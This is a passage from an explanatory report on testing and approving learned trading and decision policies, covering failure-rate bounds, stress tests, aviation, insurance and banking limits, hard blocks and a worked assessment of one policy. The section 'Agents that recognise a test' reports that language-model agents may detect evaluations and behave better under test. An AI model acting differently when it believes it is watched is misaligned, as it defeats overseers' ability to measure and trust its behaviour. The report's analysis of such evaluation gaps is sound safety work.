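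The better evidence for herding comes from conventional investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that these funds helped push up French bond yields when they reduced their borrowing, although the effect on other markets was limited. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar policies to herd, but nobody has yet measured how much AI agents would add to herding.

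### Agents that recognise a test

An agent based on a language model may work out that it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, estimates based on test runs can understate its failure rate in deployment, even when the test is large. Suppose an agent recognises 99.9% of tests and never breaks a rule when it does. Of 30,000 clean runs, only about 30 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. By the zero-failure bound, those 30 runs rule out only failure rates above about 10%, whereas 30,000 such runs would rule out rates above about one in 10,000.

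Stress tests are particularly easy for an agent to recognize as tests because extreme conditions look artificial. An agent that receives reports of a 16% market crash, a failed price feed and an urgent request from a manager within an hour has good evidence that it is being tested. The results may then show how the agent behaves when it detects a test, rather than how it would behave in a real crisis.

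An agent that recognises a test may behave as it always would, or it may take risks it would avoid if it believed real money was at stake, so recognition does not always make the estimate too low. An assessor can check whether recognition changes behaviour by running the same task twice, once with telltale signs such as invented company names and once without. A large difference in behaviour shows that the test results cannot represent real use. A small difference is less informative, because the agent may rely on signs the assessor did not know to remove.

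### Scenarios nobody thought of

Critics object that stress scenarios are limited to what the people writing them can imagine. A committee that remembers one crisis tends to prepare for another like it, and a policy that passes every scenario tested may fail in one that was left out. The firm may also have an interest in choosing scenarios that its policy will pass.

Reverse stress tests partly address this objection because they start from the loss, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the cause first. But they can reveal only causes that the analyst's model of the loss includes. The formula for the hedging policy has no term for a trading partner that goes bankrupt and fails to pay, so solving it for a loss of 5 million euros would never reveal that danger.

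Hazard analysis makes the search more systematic, but people still have to define the losses, the hazards and the phases of a mission. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes three analysts, two of them experts in reinforcement learning, who met regularly for about half a year to apply STPA to learned policies for injecting insulin. Because the technology was still at the research stage, they did not consider how a hospital or patient would operate it, though many of the dangers might arise there. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every way to cause a loss, and that even systematic disturbances may miss rare cases.

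Automated search can try combinations that a person would not think of. Breeden suggests that AI agents could generate crisis scenarios from many kinds of data, possibly with a "digital twin" that simulates how participants in the financial system interact. The search is still limited to what the simulator can represent. CVaR and the stability measure do not require a scenario, because they cover every reweighting of the outcomes, but they cannot add new outcomes.

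A stress test can also be useful if its scenario never happens, because the safeguards it leads to may protect against losses from other causes. If the bank limits daily sales to 40 million euros to guard against a false price, the limit also helps against a software bug or a mistyped order that nobody considered. It doesn't protect against losses from trading too little, so the bank would have to test the policy again with the limit in place.

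## How do test results become a decision to deploy?

After testing, a firm may have an upper limit on the failure probability, a bound on CVaR and the losses from several stress tests. To turn these into a decision, it needs to set a limit beforehand on the tail risk it will accept. The best-known limits of this kind come from aviation, insurance and banking. The reasoning behind them is useful, although none of them was written for the actions of a learned policy.

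### Limits in aviation, insurance and banking

Aircraft designers have to show that each kind of catastrophic system failure will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit comes from records showing roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to system failures. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have at most one such accident in 10 million hours. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European guidance text, explains the remaining factor of 100. Nobody can check the total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft, so regulators "arbitrarily" assumed about 100 kinds of failure that would prevent a safe landing and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk.

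In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. The limit is one failure per billion flight hours. If all aircraft of a type fly 100 million hours in total, one kind of failure at this limit would occur 0.1 times on average, which meets the requirement. But 100 kinds at the limit would together cause about ten accidents.

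The FAA treats such numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. It also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however reliable, and to make sure the failure is not catastrophic. For complex software, it relies partly on a controlled development process, because methods designed for simpler systems may miss errors.

Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. This capital is the VaR of the whole business at a tail fraction of 0.5% over one year. An insurer that only just met this standard every year would have a 14% chance of ruin within 30 years.

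The standard covers the whole company, so a single decision policy could do a lot of damage without causing a breach. In *Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes*, Dong (2025) trains a policy that raises or cuts an insurer's reserves for future claims by up to 10% at a time. Too small a reserve risks breaching the capital rules, and too large a reserve ties up money. Training penalizes the average shortfall in the worst 5% to 10% of recent cases. It also penalizes any fall below a minimum reserve, which Dong describes as a stylized constraint, not a literal capital requirement. A 5% tail is ten times as large as the one the law uses, so good results in the worst 5% of cases would not show that the insurer meets the legal standard.

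Banking supervisors count how often a bank's daily loss exceeds its VaR forecast at 1%, a practice that dates back to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the three zones by the chance of landing in each over 250 days:

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
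|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of models with twice the permitted exception rate. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would accept 97% of the models with twice the permitted rate. The Committee therefore decided against a single threshold. In the amber zone, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before taking action. With five exceptions, the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement rises 13%, from 1.5 to 1.7, which is roughly the increase needed to turn a VaR at 2% into a VaR at 1% if losses are normally distributed.

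The zones assess the accuracy of a forecast, not the trading itself.

### Estimates and upper limits

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a threshold rule for policies in general. A policy may act only if

failure probability ≤ ε and CVaR ≤ κ

where the institution chooses ε and κ. Among the policies that qualify, it uses the one with the best average.

Duffey demonstrates the rule on two simulated policies, one aggressive and one cautious, with 200,000 runs each. A run has 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad for the rest of the run. In good conditions, the aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and the cautious one earns 1.0. In bad conditions, both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when the bad conditions begin. A run fails if it loses 40 or more in total.

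| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Failure probability | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| CVaR at 5% | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The rule rejects the aggressive policy and accepts the cautious one. Duffey does not state the values of ε and κ, but 5% and 40 would give this result. The example is easy because the cautious policy also has a slightly better average, so there is no trade-off between safety and average performance, and 200,000 runs leave a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points. Simulation isn't necessary either, because the aggressive policy fails exactly when conditions turn bad within the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%.

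Duffey lets the institution decide whether to apply the rule to the estimates or to cautious confidence limits. With 200,000 runs the choice hardly matters, but with 100 runs and an ε of 5% it matters a lot:

| Rule | Failures allowed | Aggressive policy passes | Cautious policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at most 5% | 5 | 20% of the time | 98% |
| Upper 95% limit at most 5% | 1 | 0.3% | 40% |

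Using the upper confidence limit makes a bad policy unlikely to pass by luck, but it also rejects many good policies when the test is small. With 1,000 runs, the cautious policy would almost always pass and the aggressive one almost never would. An assessor who checks both the failure probability and CVaR can use 95% confidence for each. A policy that exceeds the permitted level of either can pass only if that check is wrong, so its chance of passing is still at most 5%.

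In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply a rule of this kind to language-model agents and the people who check their work. In their case study, agents answer questions about patients' records and state how confident they are. A human reviews answers below a confidence threshold. The developer chooses the threshold on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on a separate set. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches the target.

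Two of the 16 systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Sonnet 5. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. When nobody has measured the reviewers' own success rate, the method requires an assumed value, and it can be used to calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify. A system's success rate counts every failure equally, so it is a poor measure of tail risk, but the method allows an additional limit on CVaR.

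### Choosing the best of 20

Developers often train many versions of a policy and keep the one that tests best. Suppose 20 versions each fail once in 1,000 runs on average. In a test of 1,000 runs, each has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so about seven would show none. If the developer picks one of the seven and reports no failures in 1,000 runs, the report is true but misleading, because the chosen version is no safer than the other 19.

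Choosing the version with the best test results also makes the confidence limit unreliable. A test of 1,000 runs with no failures normally rules out failure rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence. If all 20 versions fail in 0.3% of runs, each has a 5% chance of passing such a test without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The firm could correct for this by testing every version at a stricter confidence level, which would take 2,000 runs for each, or 40,000 in all. It would need fewer runs if it chose a version using the existing results and then tested only that version on 1,000 new runs.

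The fresh runs count only if the policy stays the same. Chatrath and colleagues require new cases after any change a developer makes in response to the results. Even with new cases each time, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad policy will pass. If a firm submits ten bad policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A supervisor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

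### What a smaller tail costs

A policy with less tail risk can perform worse on average. For example, a firm that chooses policy A over B gives up 0.05 euros per decision on average to avoid B's large losses.

Some policies have a small tail because they do very little, like Tetteh and Fleming's robots that largely stopped doing their task. An agent that passes every refund request to an employee never pays a wrong refund. Chatrath and colleagues calculate the success rate of agent and reviewers together as

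(share accepted × success rate of accepted work) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

A policy that hands every case to reviewers who are right 95% of the time will score 95% regardless of its own ability, but it saves no work. An assessor can reveal this by reporting the share of cases the policy handles itself. The firm can also set a minimum level of usefulness, such as requiring the lower confidence limit on the policy's average gain to exceed the current method's average gain.

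Duffey points out that a small change in the limits can change which policies qualify. The assessor can report whether slightly different limits would have reversed the verdict, but the firm should not move the limits after seeing the results.

### Limits on what the policy can do

If a policy passes all n test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, so firms also limit the damage an unseen failure could do. In 2024, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed such limits at investment firms to follow up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which a mistaken Citigroup order set off. They found that most firms had controls on orders before they reach the market, but practices often differed and were not always robust.

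EU rules require five kinds of pre-trade control: a permitted price range, a maximum value per order, a maximum volume per order, a limit on the number of messages, and a limit on how often a strategy can repeat automatically. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn them. A limit that a trader can lift alone, or evade by splitting the order, is not a hard block. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss even a soft block. It expects firms to test the controls before use, after major changes, and after any incident that casts doubt on them.

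Capping the loss on each decision does not cap the total loss. A policy that makes 4,000 decisions a day, each with a maximum loss of 1,000 euros, can lose 4 million euros in a day. Knight Capital's small trades added up in this way. ESMA therefore considers it insufficient to limit only the small parts of a split order. It expects firms to limit the original order as well and to check the running total of the parts, which would catch a program stuck in a loop.

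An automatic stop on losses also needs a limit on open positions, because these can keep losing money after the policy stops trading:

largest total loss = losses taken before the stop + open positions × largest loss on each

Stopping a policy can be dangerous. A bank that halts its hedging policy in a crash no longer has a working hedge, so it has to plan what happens after the stop. ESMA says that EU rules require both the trader in charge and a risk function independent of that trader to monitor trading in real time. It does not consider the head of the trading desk independent enough to serve as the risk function.

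A program can also correct each action before it takes effect. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) adds a step that changes each proposed trade as little as possible until it satisfies all the limits, and records which limit forced the change so that validators can check the corrections. In simulated markets, no trade broke a hard limit as long as a trade existed that satisfied all of them. There may be no such trade if, for example, a position is far above its permitted size and another limit restricts how quickly the policy can sell.

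Gradual release limits how many failures occur before the firm notices a problem. After n decisions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next m decisions could still bring up to 3m/n failures on average. If each stage has as many decisions as all the earlier stages combined, this limit is three failures, no matter how many decisions came before. Lowering it to 0.3 requires limiting each stage to a tenth of the decisions made so far. Even a very slow release therefore cannot guarantee that the next stage will be free of failures.

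### A complete assessment of policy B

Suppose a firm uses policy A and wants to replace it with B. Each decision sells a contract that usually brings in 1.10 euros and whose terms limit the loss to 1,000 euros. The firm expects to make a million decisions a year, or 4,000 per trading day. B's true failure rate is one in 10,000, but the assessor does not know this.

Before testing, the firm and the assessor agree on the following:

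- A failure is any decision that brings in less than 1.10 euros. A run that crashes or gives no result also counts, just as the Basel Committee counts a day with missing figures as an exception.
- The firm can bear about 200 losses of 1,000 euros a year, so the failure rate must be at most 2 in 10,000. This corresponds to a CVaR at 1% of about 19 euros.
- B must have a higher average gain than A, which gains 0.95 euros every time.
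- The first two requirements on B's performance, and the average, must hold at the 95% confidence limit and not just for the estimates.

The requirement on the average is the hardest to meet. With 2 failures in 10,000 decisions, B would gain only 0.90 euros on average. To beat A, it has to fail less than 1.5 times in 10,000. The assessor therefore plans a test of 500,000 simulated decisions, each in a separate situation:

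| Failures in 500,000 decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Pass |
| 61 to 89 | Undecided |
| 90 or more | Fail, because B is worse than A on average |

A policy no better than A on average would pass less than 5% of the time. B has a 93% chance of passing if its failure rate is one in 10,000.

B was the best of 20 versions in the developers' own runs, so the firm freezes it and the assessor tests it on new runs. The test produces 52 failures, each a loss of 1,000 euros.

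| | Estimate | 95% confidence limit | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 decisions | 1.04 | At most 1.31 | At most 2 |
| CVaR at 1% (euros) | 9.3 | At most 12.0 | At most 19 |
| Average gain (euros) | 1.00 | At least 0.97 | More than 0.95 |

B meets all the requirements, but the test used separate situations, so it cannot show whether failures occur together. The assessor examines the 52 failures and finds that the same market condition caused all of them. In a stress test where this condition lasts all day, every contract fails and the firm loses 4 million euros.

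The firm cannot bear such a loss, so it adds two hard blocks. B may have no more than 20 contracts open at once, and it may not sell another contract after five large losses in a day. Whenever B sells a contract, it has had at most four large losses that day and has at most 20 contracts open, so it can lose no more than 24,000 euros. At the measured failure rate, five independent losses in one day would occur about once in 50 years, so the stop should rarely interrupt normal trading. If the stop reset every morning, B could still lose 6 million euros over 250 trading days, so only the independent risk function may restart the policy, and only after finding the cause.

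The assessor tests both blocks by entering a 21st contract and five artificial losses, then replays ordinary days to check that the blocks rarely stop normal trades.

B then handles 5% of the firm's decisions for 20 days. These 4,000 decisions are too few to measure the failure rate, but they can reveal differences between the simulator and the market. Next, B handles 25% for 60 days, or 60,000 decisions. The firm expects about six failures at the measured rate and ends the trial if there are 12 or more. The chance of reaching 12 is about 3% if the measured rate is right, and 96% if the true rate is three times as high.

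The assessor approves this version of B for this contract and volume, with the hard blocks in place and subject to the trial. The firm should still expect about 100 losses a year of 1,000 euros each. The verdict also depends on how loss is defined, because counting harm to other people could make B worse than A.

### The file and when it expires

ESMA wants supervisors to be able to judge a firm's testing from its documents. For policy B, the file should contain:

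| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Code, trained model, training data, and the results of the 19 other versions |
| Permitted use | Type of contract, and at most 4,000 decisions a day |
| Loss | What it counts, and why it leaves out harm to others |
| Test plan | Requirements and the reasons for them, number of runs, and a date before the test |
| Test distribution | Source of the situations, known gaps, and evidence that the simulator is realistic |
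| Results | All 52 failures with explanations, estimates and confidence limits |
| Stress tests | All scenarios, including the loss of 4 million euros |
| Hard blocks | Their values, test results, and who may change them |
| Release | Both stages, and the number of failures that ends the trial |
| Approval | Who approved the policy, and their independence from the trading desk |

The explanations follow the practice of the Basel Committee, which requires banks to explain every exception.

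Material changes such as retraining call for a new assessment, and so does a change to the hard blocks. The firm should also reassess B if any of the following happens:

- B fails more than 131 times in a million decisions, the upper limit from the test.
- The automatic stop triggers.
- A contract loses more than 1,000 euros, which its terms should make impossible.
- The market condition behind the failures becomes about 50% more common than in the test, since B would then no longer beat A.
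- The hard blocks prevent trades more and more often. ESMA expects firms to keep count of this.

EU rules also require firms to review and validate their trading algorithms every year, even if nothing has changed. If the firm keeps policy A ready for use, it can switch back while the assessor examines B again.
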